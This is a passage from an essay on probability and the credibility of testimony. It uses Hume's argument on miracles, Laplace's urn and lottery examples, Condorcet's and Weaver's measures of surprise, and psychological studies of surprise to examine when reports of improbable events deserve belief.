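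After one story, the probability that the meeting happened is just over 50 per cent, and so is the probability that Henry is a liar. The same evidence supports both. Before Henry spoke, there was a 98 per cent probability that he was honest and that no such meeting had happened. His story rules this out, so the two remaining explanations both become more probable. McGrew suspects that Fogelin overlooked this and assumed that evidence against a witness cannot also be evidence for what the witness says.

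After a second story, the probability that Henry is a liar rises to about 99 per cent, and the probability of each meeting falls to about 2 per cent. After a third, the probability of each meeting falls to barely more than its original 1 per cent. Henry's lying would explain all of his stories, while each meeting would explain only one. McGrew compares this with someone who wins three separate lotteries of 100 tickets each. The wins have the same combined probability as one win in a lottery of a million tickets, but they are better evidence of cheating, because one cheat could explain all three.

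She concludes that Henry's case does not carry over to a witness who reports a single event, however improbable it is. This is a good reply to Fogelin, but a report of a single event can still be probably false, as the report of the white ball is. That report raises the probability of the white ball about ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, so it is evidence, but not enough for belief.

McGrew claimed in 2025 that testimony to a merely specific outcome does not lower a witness's credibility. To check this, suppose a listener thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a witness is careful and makes one error in 100, and a 10 per cent chance that he is careless and wrong half the time.

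If a witness reports that number 79 was drawn from a thousand numbers, the listener learns nothing about how careful the witness is. A careful witness usually reports 79 because it was drawn, while a careless one often does so by mistake, but if neither favours any number, each has a one in a thousand chance of reporting it.

The white ball is different because a careful witness would announce it in about 11 draws out of 1,000, and a careless one in 500. So when the witness says "white", the listener's confidence that he is careful falls from 90 to about 17 per cent, while the probability that the white ball was drawn rises from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent. As in McGrew's analysis of Henry, the report supports the event and also counts against the witness.

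### More than one witness to the white ball

Suppose that two independent witnesses, each known to be wrong one time in ten, both say that the white ball came out. If it did, the probability that both would say so is 9/10 × 9/10, or 81/100. If a black ball came out, it is 1/10 × 1/10, or 1/100. Taking the prior odds of 1 to 999 into account gives

1/999 × 81 = 81/999

The posterior probability of a white ball is 81/1080, or 7.5 per cent. This is about eight times the probability after the first witness, but it is still low. A third witness who agreed would raise it to 42 per cent, and a fourth to 87 per cent. If the first two witnesses had instead agreed on number 79 out of a thousand, the odds in favour would be about 81,000 to 1.

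An anonymous essay in the Royal Society's journal in 1699, an early attempt to calculate the value of agreement, left this difference out. It held that if two reporters each give five-sixths of certainty, together they leave a doubt of one-sixth of one-sixth, or 1/36. For two witnesses who are each right nine times in ten, this rule gives 99 per cent whatever they report, which is far from correct for the white ball.

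Agreement among witnesses can also "give back" credibility that one witness lost, as McGrew writes. The figures below extend the example of the witness who may be careful or careless by adding witnesses about whom the listener is equally uncertain.

| Independent witnesses who say "white" | Probability that the first witness is careful | Probability that the white ball came out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% |
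| 1 | 17% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 31% | 20% |
| 3 | 79% | 80% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |

The second witness restores only part of the first witness's lost credibility. By the fourth, the listener trusts the first witness slightly more than at the start, because that witness now appears to have been right about something careless people often get wrong.

The mathematician Charles Babbage argued in 1838 that enough independent witnesses can overcome any improbability, if each tells the truth more often than not. Earman shows that each witness need only be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not, by a margin that does not shrink too quickly from one witness to the next. Suppose that witnesses say "white" for 90 per cent of white balls and 60 per cent of black ones. They would be wrong about most of the balls in the urn, but if 18 of them independently said "white", it would be more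 likely than not that the white ball had been drawn.

Independent reports are much harder to find outside urn examples. Earman notes that many Americans believe aliens have abducted them, and that many draw similar pictures of their captors. He takes the similarity as evidence of the influence of television and other media, not of abductions. If people have all seen the same programmes, their false reports are likely to agree, so another matching report adds little evidence. He says physical evidence, such as pieces of a flying saucer, would sway him.

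Witnesses can also report events that are ordinary separately but extraordinary together. Laplace mentions one witness who says a man was dead a fortnight ago and another who says he was alive yesterday. To model this, he takes one urn with a million white balls and another with a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other, and then draws a ball from that second urn. Two witnesses, each right nine times in ten, report one draw each, and both say "white". Each report is 90 per cent credible by itself. But if both are true, a white ball must have been put among a million black ones and then drawn out again. The probability that both witnesses are right is only about 1 in 222,000.

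### Whether a miracle is like the lottery or the urn

Hume's diminution principle therefore fails for the lottery but works for the urn. Earman uses the urn to separate two meanings of the Roman saying about Cato. If a witness has any chance of lying or misperceiving, we can add enough black balls to make his report of the white one unbelievable. So for any such witness, there is some story that we should not believe on his word alone. It does not follow that some story would be unbelievable from every possible witness, because with a finite number of balls, a witness with a low enough false-report probability could make the white ball credible. With 999 black balls and one white one, a witness who mistook colours once in a million reports would make the white ball 99.9 per cent probable.

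Earman then asks which model fits a report that a man walked across a lake without support. If the alternative is always an empty lake, the case resembles the urn. However many ways the lake could be empty, they all look the same to the witness, as the black balls do. More ways for it to be empty would make the miracle less probable beforehand without making a false report any less likely.

But if no one walked on the water, the witness might have seen any of several different things, which would make the case more like the lottery. The lake might have been empty, or a man might have been hanging over it from a balloon by wires too fine to see. A witness who saw the man on the wires would very probably report a man walking on water, so we would need to know how often anyone arranges such a trick. Earman concludes that whether the diminution principle applies to religious miracles varies from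 case to case, because it depends on what the witness would have seen if the miracle had not happened.

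## Telling a surprising outcome from a merely specific one

Most people would be surprised to hear that the white ball was drawn from Laplace's urn, but not that number 79 was, even if the white ball is number 79. Several writers have looked for a quantity that is high for a white ball drawn from among black ones but not for a winning lottery ticket.

### Condorcet's proper probability

Condorcet, in *Suite du mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, a memoir from the 1780s, describes two camps of philosophers. One camp could not accept that a sensible man deserves as much belief when he says that a woman has given birth to twelve boys as when he says that she has given birth to one. The other camp held that testimony always keeps its full force, since nobody doubts a trustworthy man who says that ticket 256 won first prize in a lottery of 100,000 tickets, although the odds against it were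 99,999 to 1.

Condorcet thought that each camp was right about its own example. He proposed to replace the prior probability, p, with the "proper probability" of the event, which compares p with the average probability of the other possible results:

proper probability = p ÷ (p + average probability of the other results)

Every ticket, including 256, had a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning, so the proper probability of 256 winning is 1/2. Condorcet then treats this figure as the prior probability and combines it with the witness's reliability. Since 1/2 means even odds, a report from a witness who is right 99 times in 100 makes it 99 per cent probable that ticket 256 won.

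He also considers a pack of ten cards from which someone draws more than once, with the same card able to come up again. Two particular cards, such as the three and the seven, can come out in either order, so together they have a probability of 2/100. The seven has only a 1/100 chance of coming out twice. For a witness who is right 99 times in 100, Condorcet's formula gives these results:

| Report | Proper probability | Probability after the report |
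|---|---|---|
| A named card, in one draw | 1/2 | 99.0% |
| The same named card twice | 54/153 | 98.2% |
| The same named card three times | 219/1218 | 95.6% |

Bayes's theorem gives these same answers if the witness's mistakes are spread evenly over the other results, so that q is one divided by the number of those results. Condorcet's rule also gives Laplace's answer for the white ball. The only possible results are "white" and "black", so the proper probability of white is 1/1000, and the report of a witness who is right nine times in ten raises it to about 0.9 per cent.

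The rule goes wrong when the report is less specific. Suppose the witness says that the same card came out twice, without saying which. Condorcet averages over the ten cards and gets a proper probability of 1/3, slightly lower than the 54/153 for one named card. He admits that this looks odd but defends it. Prior probabilities cannot behave this way, because whenever the seven comes out twice, some card has come out twice. He had earlier tried a rule that grouped similar results and gave 1/10 here, which is correct for a witness who can only report "same" or "different". He abandoned it partly because deciding which results are similar seemed arbitrary to him.

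Condorcet's own rule has a similar problem, because it depends on which results someone chooses to list. He supposes that one man in 20 million has lived to 120, and considers a report that someone has just died at that age. By listing every age up to 130 as a possible result, he raises the figure from one in 20 million to about one in 154,000 (the printed version is missing a digit). This would be reasonable if people who misreport an age were as likely to say 43 as 120. But people who exaggerate prefer remarkable ages, so a false report is much more likely to give the age as 120 than the rule assumes.

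Condorcet's main historical example is the seven kings of Rome, who supposedly reigned for a total of 257 years. Voltaire had used the improbable length of their reigns to question early Roman history. Condorcet calculates that a total of exactly 257 years has a probability of about 1 in 1,300. Since he counts 414 possible totals, the proper probability is about 1/4, and ordinary historians could make the story credible. But Voltaire objected to the length of the reigns, and he would have objected just as much to 256 or 258 years. On Condorcet's own assumptions about ages and mortality, seven reigns have a probability of only about 1 in 100 of lasting 257 years or more. Condorcet's rule rightly ignores the improbability of the exact number, but it also hides most of the improbability of such long reigns.

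### Weaver's surprise index

The American mathematician Warren Weaver proposed another measure in 1948. As *A surprising result about surprise index* explains, Weaver adds up the squares of the probabilities of all the possible results, then divides by the probability of the result that occurred:

surprise index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²) ÷ probability of the actual result

The sum of squares is the average probability of the results we get if we repeat the draw many times. An index of 100 therefore means the actual result was a hundred times less probable than average.

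In a fair lottery with a thousand numbers, the sum is 1,000 × (1/1000)², or 1/1000. Dividing by the winning number's probability, also 1/1000, gives an index of 1, and the answer is the same for a lottery of any size. For the white ball among 999 black ones, the index is

(0.001² + 0.999²) ÷ 0.001 = 998

This seems to be just what we wanted. But if we number the balls and list the possible results by number, the white ball's index falls to 1. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin can have at least three different indexes, depending on how we list the results:

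| How we list the results | Possible results | Index for ten heads |
|---|---|---|
| By the exact order of heads and tails | 1,024 | 1 |
| By the number of heads | 11 | about 180 |
| As "all heads" or "anything else" | 2 | about 1,022 |

Even an irregular sequence such as HHTHTTHTTH has a surprise index of 1,022 if we group the possible results as "HHTHTTHTTH" and "anything else". Condorcet's proper probability also depends on how we group the results. It is 1/1000 for a ball described as the white one and 1/2 for the same ball described as number 79.

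When we judge a witness's report, the right partition of the outcomes depends on what the witness might have said. If we watch the draw ourselves, we need some other reason to group all the black balls together, and neither formula gives one.

### Outcomes that cast doubt on the draw

According to Baras and Na'aman's *What Makes Something Surprising?* (2022), the philosopher Paul Horwich suggested in 1982 that an improbable outcome is surprising when it casts doubt on our beliefs about the circumstances, including the beliefs that made it seem improbable. For example, the combination 1-2-3-4-5-6 has a probability of one in 13,983,816 in a 6-from-49 lottery only if the machine mixes the balls properly and nobody interferes. When that combination comes out, we may wonder whether both conditions held.

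To see how the calculation works, suppose that one draw in 100,000 is not random, because of a fault or a fraud, and that one in 100 of these bad draws produces 1-2-3-4-5-6. (Both figures are invented.) The combination is then about 140,000 times as probable in a bad draw as in a fair one. The odds that the draw was bad become

1/99,999 × 140,000 = 1.4

This is a probability of about 58 per cent, up from 0.001 per cent.

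Suppose 6-17-21-28-37-42 comes out instead. If the other bad draws are spread evenly over the remaining combinations, this one is about as probable in a bad draw as in a fair one, so the probability that the draw was bad stays at about one in 100,000. The two combinations are equally improbable in a fair draw, but only 1-2-3-4-5-6 gives us reason to doubt that the draw was fair.

The result depends heavily on the invented figures. A thief would probably avoid such a conspicuous combination, so most of the bad draws that produce it would have to come from faults or practical jokes. If only one bad draw in 10,000 produced it, the probability of a bad draw would rise only to 1.4 per cent.

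An irregular combination can also be suspicious. Suppose the lottery director's brother has bought a single ticket, with the numbers 6-17-21-28-37-42, and that one bad draw in ten is rigged in his favour. If his numbers come up, the probability that the draw was bad is about 93 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about the brother would see nothing odd in the result.

Horwich's account avoids the partition problem. Painting numbers on the balls doesn't change the probability that either a fair draw or a rigged one will produce the white ball, so our doubts about the draw are the same whether we call the ball "white" or "number 79". However, the account requires some idea of what else might have produced the result, and how often it would.

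### Outcomes with short descriptions

People often notice that something is odd before they have another explanation in mind. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that people do this by noticing patterns where they expected randomness. For example, anyone would be astonished if rice spilled on the floor and the grains spelled out their name.

Laplace gives a similar example, in which letters on a table spell CONSTANTINOPLE. These fourteen letters have 3,632,428,800 distinct orders, and a random shuffle is as likely to produce NTOPECLASNOTIN as CONSTANTINOPLE. Laplace says we suspect a deliberate arrangement because we use the word, and would suspect nothing if it belonged to no language. This fits Horwich's account, since people often have a reason to write the name of a city but rarely have a reason to write NTOPECLASNOTIN.

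CONSTANTINOPLE is also easier to describe. It takes one familiar word, while the jumble has to be spelled out letter by letter. Dessalles (2011), in *A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability*, bases a measure of surprise on this kind of difference. He takes the complexity of an outcome to be the length, in bits, of the shortest description that an observer can find for it. Then:

unexpectedness (U) = expected complexity − observed complexity

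subjective probability = 2^(−U)

A five-digit reading on a car's mileage counter normally takes five separate digits to describe, or about 16.6 bits. But 33333 takes only one digit and an instruction to repeat it. If we ignore the instruction, the description is four digits shorter, or 13.3 bits, so the subjective probability is 1 in 10,000. This is also the true probability that five random digits will all be the same. Dessalles's measure in effect groups 33333 with numbers such as 11111 and 77777, although nobody told the observer to group them this way.

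Dessalles also wrote a small program to measure the complexity of lottery combinations. It gives 3 bits for 1-2-3-4-5-6 and 26 bits for 14-24-36-38-42-44. By the formula, the regular combination should seem about eight million times less probable than the irregular one, a figure Dessalles also gives on his website, SimplicityTheory. The two are equally probable in a fair draw, and Dessalles doesn't deny this. He is describing how people judge probability, and he says the French lottery administration should ignore such patterns.

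In *SimplicityTheory*, Dessalles (2008) accepts that his probabilities add up to more than 1, because any number of unremarkable draws can each have a probability close to 1. He sees no problem in this, since he means them to apply only after the event, but it means we can't use them as prior probabilities in Bayes's theorem.

Outcomes with short descriptions still deserve attention because there can't be many of them. Only 1,022 different strings of ones and zeros have between one and nine digits. Whatever code we use, at most 1,022 of the 14 million lottery combinations can have descriptions that short, so a fair machine will produce one of them less than once in 13,000 draws on average. Jammed machines and practical jokers probably produce simple patterns much more often. Maguire and Moser's group therefore treats an unexpected pattern as a sign that some other mechanism may have produced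 it.

This argument works only if we choose the code before we see the result. Otherwise we could always invent a code that gives the result a short description. Maguire and colleagues imagine an ancient language in which the word "chisen" means one particular irregular string of thirty ones and zeros. They point out that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount. This hardly matters for very long strings. But specifying any 6-from-49 combination takes less than 24 bits, so the fixed amount could easily be larger than the differences we want to measure.

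The observer's knowledge also matters. Dessalles's example is 28561, which looks irregular to most people, though a few will recognise it as 13 to the power of four. So we have to choose a language and an observer instead of a partition.

### Surprise without doubt

Baras and Na'aman object to any account, including Horwich's, that explains surprise only by probabilities and beliefs. In one of their examples, John and Lisa Robinson win $533 million in a lottery on their 53rd anniversary. The winning ticket is the 533rd they have ever bought, and they filled it out at 5:33 p.m. This seems surprising even if we are certain that it is pure coincidence. A friend's lottery win is also surprising, although it gives us no more reason than a stranger's win to suspect that the lottery was rigged.

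They also argue that a surprising fact need not have been improbable. One divided by 89 is equal to

0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + …

where the digits 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 begin the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so this one was never improbable, but few people would expect it.

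Baras and Na'aman conclude that surprise at a fact is fitting if the fact is both unexpected and significant to us. A friend's win is personally significant. The repeated fives and threes have what they call aesthetic significance, because they form a striking pattern. If Nostradamus had predicted the Robinsons' win, the win would be significant because it would give us a reason to revise our beliefs about what people can foresee.

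Whether an outcome is surprising depends on how significant it is compared with the alternatives. Someone who buys most of the tickets in a lottery of a thousand should not be surprised to win with ticket 822. That ticket was unlikely to be drawn, and the prize matters a great deal to the buyer, but any of the buyer's other tickets would have won the same prize.

Baras and Na'aman also disagree with the philosopher Martin Smith, who argues that it would be irrational to be surprised if a coin we knew to be fair landed heads 92 times in a row. He reasons that no single head is surprising and the tosses are independent, so the whole series cannot be surprising either. They reply that we can have good reason not to expect 92 heads even if we have no particular expectation about each toss. This seems right, since only one of the 2⁹² possible sequences is all heads.

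These are good objections to Horwich's account as a theory of the emotion of surprise, but they do not show that surprising reports need stronger evidence. A newspaper report that your friend won the lottery will surprise you much more than one that names a stranger, but it is normally just as credible. The story of the Robinsons and their fives and threes does deserve some extra suspicion, as does Price's report of ticket number 1, because people are more likely to make up a good story than a dull one.

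### What people find surprising

Psychologists have found that people's surprise does not simply increase as probability falls. *Making Sense of Surprise*, by Maguire, Maguire and Keane, describes a 2003 study in which Teigen and Keren asked people about Erik, a runner in a 5,000-metre race. Some participants read that all the runners were bunched together with two laps to go. Others read that Erik was second and far ahead of the runners behind him.

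| Erik's position | Estimated chance that he wins | Surprise if he wins, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| In a bunch with all the other runners | 14.1% | 3.96 |
| Second, behind a lone leader | 37.4% | 4.16 |

Participants thought Erik was much more likely to win from second place, but said they would be slightly more surprised if he did. The difference in surprise is only a fifth of a point, so it is safer to conclude only that the higher probability did not make his win less surprising. Teigen and Keren explain this by contrast, meaning that people are surprised when they expected something else more strongly. People expect a lone leader to win, but nobody stands out in a bunched race, so Erik's win there is more like that of one lottery ticket among many.

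Maguire, Maguire and Keane asked 84 students about the weather. When the students read that it rains one day a week, they gave rain the next day a 15 per cent chance and rated it 2.6 out of 7 for surprise. When they read that high pressure would bring clear, sunny conditions, they gave rain a 16 per cent chance but rated it 5.2 for surprise. The researchers had excluded 23 students who put the chance of rain above 20 per cent in the first case. This helped to make the two probabilities match, but it is unlikely to explain why the second surprise rating was twice the first.

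Maguire and colleagues think people are surprised by events they have trouble making sense of. Rain on one particular day is easy to reconcile with the belief that it rains once a week, but not with a forecast of sunshine. They grant that Teigen and Keren's contrast could also explain this result, but in a later experiment they found no correlation between differences in contrast and differences in surprise. On either explanation, people seem to distinguish an event that is one of several similar possibilities from one that goes against what they expected. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* likewise reports that people were less surprised by draws of bingo balls than in a weight-guessing task, and suggests this may be because all the bingo numbers were equally likely.

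People are worse at judging patterns in lotteries. Dessalles offered 26 people in a café a free lottery ticket and asked each to choose two combinations from a list of 14. Nobody chose 1-2-3-4-5-6 or 34-35-36-37-38-39, and when he asked about these, everyone felt they were virtually impossible. If people had chosen at random, the chance that all 26 would avoid both combinations would have been about 3 in 10,000. The study, which Dessalles calls preliminary, measured which tickets people chose, not how surprised they would be by a result. But they were mistaken about the regular combinations, which were as likely to win as any others.

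Maguire and Moser's group gave 130 students a different task. The researchers bought two Irish lottery tickets with randomly selected numbers and mixed each with four combinations they had chosen to be more regular. They asked the students to rank each set of five by how likely each combination was to be the real ticket. The students ranked the real one first 64 per cent of the time for one ticket and 66 per cent for the other, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

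Maguire and colleagues say that someone who applied classical probability would do no better than guessing, because every combination is equally likely in the lottery. But Bayes's theorem favours the irregular combination for anyone who suspects that the other four did not come from the lottery. In fact, the researchers had selected those four for their regularity. The students and the people in the café may have relied on the same habit of treating patterns as a sign that numbers are not random. The habit helps when someone may have tampered with the numbers, but not when choosing a ticket for a fair draw.

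### A repeated draw

In 2009, the Bulgarian national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. Maguire and colleagues note that the incident led to a commission of inquiry even though officials insisted that manipulation was impossible.

A reader who saw the repeated numbers in a single newspaper would have good reason to doubt the report, because the newspaper might have reprinted the previous result by mistake. Suppose that it misreports one result in 100, and that one in 20 of these errors is an accidental reprint. The chance that it will falsely report a repeat is then about 1 in 2,000. In a 6-from-49 lottery, the chance that a fair draw will repeat the previous one is 1 in 13,983,816. If repeats happen only by chance, the probability that the report is true is about 1 in 7,000, although a report of almost any other combination in the same newspaper would be 99 per cent likely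 to be true. In the Bulgarian case, a misprint is very unlikely because officials defended the draw, which they would hardly have done if the repeat had never happened.

The repeat would have been much less remarkable if it had matched some earlier result rather than the one immediately before. After about 4,400 draws of a 6-from-49 lottery, or 42 years at two draws a week, some combination is more likely than not to have come up twice. In a fair draw, even an immediate repeat is as probable as any other particular result, so Weaver's index is 1 if we list every combination separately. If we list the results only as "same as last time" and "different", the index is almost 14 million.

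To decide whether an immediate repeat is evidence of a fault or fraud, we need to know how often faults and fraud produce one. If they did so once in 100,000 draws, the repeats they caused would be about 140 times as common as repeats by chance. If they did so once in 100 million draws, repeats by chance would be about seven times as common. To judge which rate is nearer the truth, we have to know something about lottery machines and the people who run them. We can't work it out from the six numbers, however we describe them.

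## Conflict with background knowledge

To tell whether a repeated lottery draw is suspicious, we have to know something about lottery machines and the people who run them. We can also use this kind of background knowledge to identify extraordinary claims, which are those that could be true only if we were wrong about something we had good reason to believe.

### What counts as a conflict

A claim conflicts with background knowledge when accepting the claim would require us to give up something well supported, or to become much less confident of it. Let C be the claim and K the piece of background knowledge. If we accept C, then

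new odds of K = old odds of K × (probability of C if K is true ÷ probability of C if K is false)

A claim C conflicts with background knowledge K when K is well supported but would be doubtful or false if C were true. Whether to believe a report of C is a separate question.

Horwich's account of surprise is similar. Given the invented figures in the last section, if we accepted that 1-2-3-4-5-6 came up, we would have to doubt that the draw was fair, so the claim conflicts with our belief that the draw was fair.

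K must be supported by evidence beyond the fact that C is one possibility among many. Before a draw, we are almost certain that ticket 4,817,203 will lose, but only because there are millions of other tickets. If such beliefs counted as background knowledge, every report of a winner would conflict with one of them, and the definition would have the same problem as Hume's maxim. The belief that the lottery draws only from tickets it has sold can count, because it is based on the lottery's rules and record.

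Suppose a lottery prints ten million tickets, sells nine million, and removes the unsold numbers before the draw. The staff have a one in 900,000 chance of forgetting to remove them. If they forget, one of the unsold tickets wins one time in ten, so the overall probability that an unsold ticket wins is one in nine million. Each sold ticket has almost the same chance of winning.

| Claim | Prior probability | Probability that the staff removed the unsold numbers, if we accept the claim |
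|---|---|---|
| Ticket 4,817,203, which was sold, won | 1 in 9 million | 99.9999% |
| A ticket that was never sold won | 1 in 9 million | 0% |

If ticket 4,817,203 won, everything else we believed about the lottery can still be true. But for an unsold ticket to win, the staff must have failed to remove the unsold numbers without anyone noticing, and we might start to wonder about earlier draws too.

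Suppose a newspaper misreports one result in 100, and its mistakes are equally likely to name any wrong number, sold or unsold. If it prints 4,817,203, the report is about 99 per cent likely to be true. If it prints 9,204,518, which nobody bought, the report has only about one chance in 9,000 of being true. This is because the newspaper prints an unsold number by mistake once in 1,000 draws, while an unsold ticket really wins once in nine million.

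Ticket 4,817,203 is unlikely to win because there are so many tickets, and for the same reason the newspaper is unlikely to print that number by mistake. An unsold ticket is unlikely to win because the staff remove the unsold numbers, but removing them doesn't prevent misprints. We could still come to believe that an unsold ticket had won. For example, an apology from the lottery and refunds to nine million people would be very good evidence, because lotteries hardly ever do this without cause.

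A report can also be weak evidence when the claim doesn't conflict with background knowledge. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican describes Fred, who tests positive for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but the probability that Fred has the condition is only 1 in 1,002. His having it would contradict nothing well supported, since some people do have it. But if the test is wrong about a healthy person, the result must be positive, just as a witness who is wrong about a black ball can only say "white". So we still have to ask how a false report could arise, even when the claim conflicts with nothing.

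### How Hume's defenders answer the lottery case

Hume's defenders often reply to Hambourger's example by pointing out that somebody wins every lottery. A report that Smith won therefore agrees with experience, however small Smith's chance was. The blog post *Miracles are chimerical* (2020) makes this point in terms of resemblance, arguing that a lottery winner has almost certainly seen other people win, whereas a dead person coming back to life resembles nothing in our past experience.

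Hume similarly says it is no miracle if a man who seems healthy dies suddenly, because people have often seen such deaths, even though they are unusual. He says it would be a miracle if a dead man came to life, because nobody has observed that "in any age or country".

Coleman reads Hume as holding that an event's probability depends on whether it conforms to known laws of nature. According to *Hume, Miracles and Lotteries*, we learn those laws from uniform experience, so we can call an event a miracle only if we already recognise a uniform pattern of causes and effects that it would break. Smith's lottery win does not break such a pattern.

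Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, defends Hume in much the same way. He says Hume allows rational belief in a truly singular event if the evidence is good enough and the event does not appear to contradict any known law. Hume separates "marvels", which are rare or astonishing but fit the order of nature, from miracles, which do not. Earman calls this reply "fair enough" for lottery results and for Richard Whately's 1819 satire, which pretended to doubt Napoleon's existence because his adventures were so fantastical. Napoleon's career was astonishing, but it required no violation of a law of nature.

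Vanderburgh also discusses Coleman's suggestion that Hume was not using mathematical probability. The lowest probability on the mathematical scale means that something is impossible, but on the scale Coleman attributes to Hume, it means only that nobody has proved it. Vanderburgh traces this way of thinking to medieval law, in which two witnesses made a full proof and one witness made half a proof. If Hume thought this way, then a low chance of winning is not evidence against Smith's win.

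This helps with the lottery but not with Fred. His having the condition conforms to every known law, so a scale that measured only conformity to laws would give him no reason to doubt the test. He also has to know how rare the condition is. It is unclear, too, whether Hume avoided numbers. Vanderburgh says that Hume never speaks of probabilities in numerical terms, but Hume weighs a hundred observations against fifty and tells us to subtract the smaller number from the larger.

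Owen defends a more mathematical reading of Hume in *Hume versus Price on miracles and prior probabilities* (1987). He separates the reliability of a witness, which is the probability that the witness will report an event if it happens, from the credibility of the testimony, which is the probability that the event happened if the witness reports it. Owen argues that Hume was right to think credibility depends on the prior probability as well as on reliability. Laplace's examples of the white ball and number 79 show the difference, since the witnesses are equally reliable but only the report of number 79 is credible.

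Owen's distinction answers Price's argument about the heap of balls, but it does not defend the maxim in the lottery case, because drawing the white ball and drawing number 79 have the same prior probability. We need the false-report probability to explain why one report is credible and the other is not.

Millican defends Hume on many points but accepts that such cases refute the maxim. His example is a BBC radio report that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up stopped all the leading horses at the 23rd fence. Listeners were right to believe the report, although even an error rate of one report in 20 would make a mistake far more probable beforehand than this exact story. An announcer who got the race wrong would be unlikely to come up with this particular horse, jockey and accident, and the story contradicts nothing we know about horse racing.

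Millican also doubts that Hume can answer the objection by saying he meant events contrary to experience, not merely rare ones. In *Of Miracles*, Hume treats miracles as the most extreme kind of extraordinary event and applies the same principles to them as to the rest. He distinguishes the two in a footnote, but Millican thinks the distinction plays no significant part in the argument. If Hume wanted a stricter standard for miracles, he would have to argue for it.

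Millican proposes a different maxim, that testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report of that specific event would be even less probable than the event itself. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, he says this can be proved mathematically, on the plausible assumption that the event is less likely to happen than to go unreported if it does happen. His maxim gives the right answer for Smith, Foinavon and Fred without mentioning laws of nature. The reply that lottery wins agree with experience is therefore a good reason not to call them extraordinary, but it is doubtful as an account of what Hume wrote.

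### Whether a miracle is contrary to experience

Price argues that even miracles are only "different from experience", not contrary to it. If he saw a man calm a storm with a word, he says, all his past experience would remain the same, and he would have seen something new. Past experience shows what happened on other occasions, so Price considers it "entirely negative" as evidence about this occasion.

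Price is right that our observations of storms not responding to shouted orders would still be true. But we use those observations to support the belief that storms do not respond to orders, and that belief would have to change. The definition of conflict applies to the belief, not to the observations.

Price had an answer to this, because he thought experience never gives us reason to believe that a pattern will always continue. He imagines a solid object with an unknown number of sides that has landed on the same face a million times. He thinks it is extremely likely to land on that face on the next throw, but that we have no reason to think it will never land on another. Earman shows that both conclusions follow from the way Bayes assigned prior probabilities. The probability of the same face on the next throw is 1,000,001 in 1,000,002, while the probability that it will come up forever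 is zero. Earman remarks that every law would then be certain to have an exception eventually.

This does not help someone who reports a particular exception. Even for Price, if a million storms had continued after being ordered to stop, it would be overwhelmingly probable that the next one would too. A report that the next storm stopped when ordered would conflict with that expectation, whether or not we believed in a law that always holds.

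Elsewhere Price accepts that some reports face real counter-evidence. If he believed a person was in one place and heard that the person was in another, he would accept the report only once he had more reason to trust it than his own belief. This is a conflict in the sense defined here, although no law of nature is involved. Price calls such cases apparent impossibilities and says that they are quite unlike improbabilities, but that evidence can overcome them. Most people would think it impossible to light spirits by touching them with ice, but they would believe it if they saw it done.

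Millican thinks Hume picked the wrong belief for a miracle to conflict with. A Christian agrees with Hume that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, and she insists on it, because a resurrection would not show that Jesus was divine if people often rose from the dead. She and Hume disagree about whether God made an exception. More observations of dead people staying dead will not settle this, since both expect them.

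According to Millican, the best reason to reject reports of miracles is that we have no good evidence of supernatural intervention in general. On his account, such a report conflicts with the belief that no supernatural being intervenes in nature, and the conflict is stronger when that belief is better supported. He imagines reports from every inhabited land that the stars had moved to spell out a verse of the Bible in Greek. He thinks these reports, if clearly independent, could establish a miracle even after a long history without any.

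### Mill's distinction and Campbell's ferry

John Stuart Mill tried to separate rare events from incredible ones in *A System of Logic* (1843), in a chapter on the grounds of disbelief. He distinguished the improbability of an event before it happens from the improbability that a report of it is true. The odds are five to one against throwing an ace with a fair die, but this is no reason to doubt a witness who says someone threw one, because every throw produces some face and each face is as improbable as the ace.

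Mill gives the date of someone's death as another example. The odds against a man dying on a given day may be thousands to one. Someone who guessed that he died yesterday would almost certainly be wrong, but we would readily believe a neighbour who told us he had. He had to die on some day, and every day was improbable. In both of Mill's examples, as in a lottery, we already know that one of many improbable things must happen.

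Mill thought that Campbell and others had misunderstood Hume by treating merely unlikely events as counterexamples. In Campbell's example, a stranger says that a ferry has sunk after 2,000 safe crossings. This is a harder case than the die, because the ferry never had to sink, and the probable outcome, a safe crossing, happens nearly every time.

Suppose our only evidence about the ferry is its 2,000 safe crossings. The rule of succession, which follows from Bayes's way of assigning prior probabilities, gives it a 1 in 2,002 chance of being lost on the next crossing. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a stranger would tell us about a real sinking half the time and would falsely report one after 1 in 40,000 safe crossings. The likelihood ratio is then 20,000, and the posterior odds are about 10 to 1 that the ferry sank. Campbell was right that the stranger's word is good evidence,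 provided that strangers rarely make such reports falsely.

If we accept the report that the ferry sank, our estimate of the risk on each crossing rises to about 1 in 1,000. We have to give up the idea that this ferry never sinks, but that idea was never well supported, because we know that boats sink. A report that the ferry flew across would conflict with much more of what we know. Both events would be unprecedented for this ferry, so we can't tell from its record alone which claim is extraordinary.

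Mill allowed that we may rightly disbelieve a report of a rare event if some other explanation departs less from the ordinary course of events, as a false positive does in Fred's case. He was much stricter about laws of causation. Earman quotes him as saying that a claim which contradicts a law supported by a "complete induction" is "to be disbelieved totally". Earman objects that this would also prevent scientific progress. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and have never confirmed that one decayed, but they still spend money on experiments to look for proton decay. They treat the stability of protons as well supported but open to correction.

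Mill's rule is less severe on miracles than this suggests. He says that an event contradicts a law of causation only if the cause was present, nothing counteracted it, and the effect still failed to follow. A believer in miracles says that God did counteract it. Mill therefore concludes that the argument against miracles can persuade only people who do not already believe in a being with such power. Millican's view is similar.

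### The prince who had never seen ice

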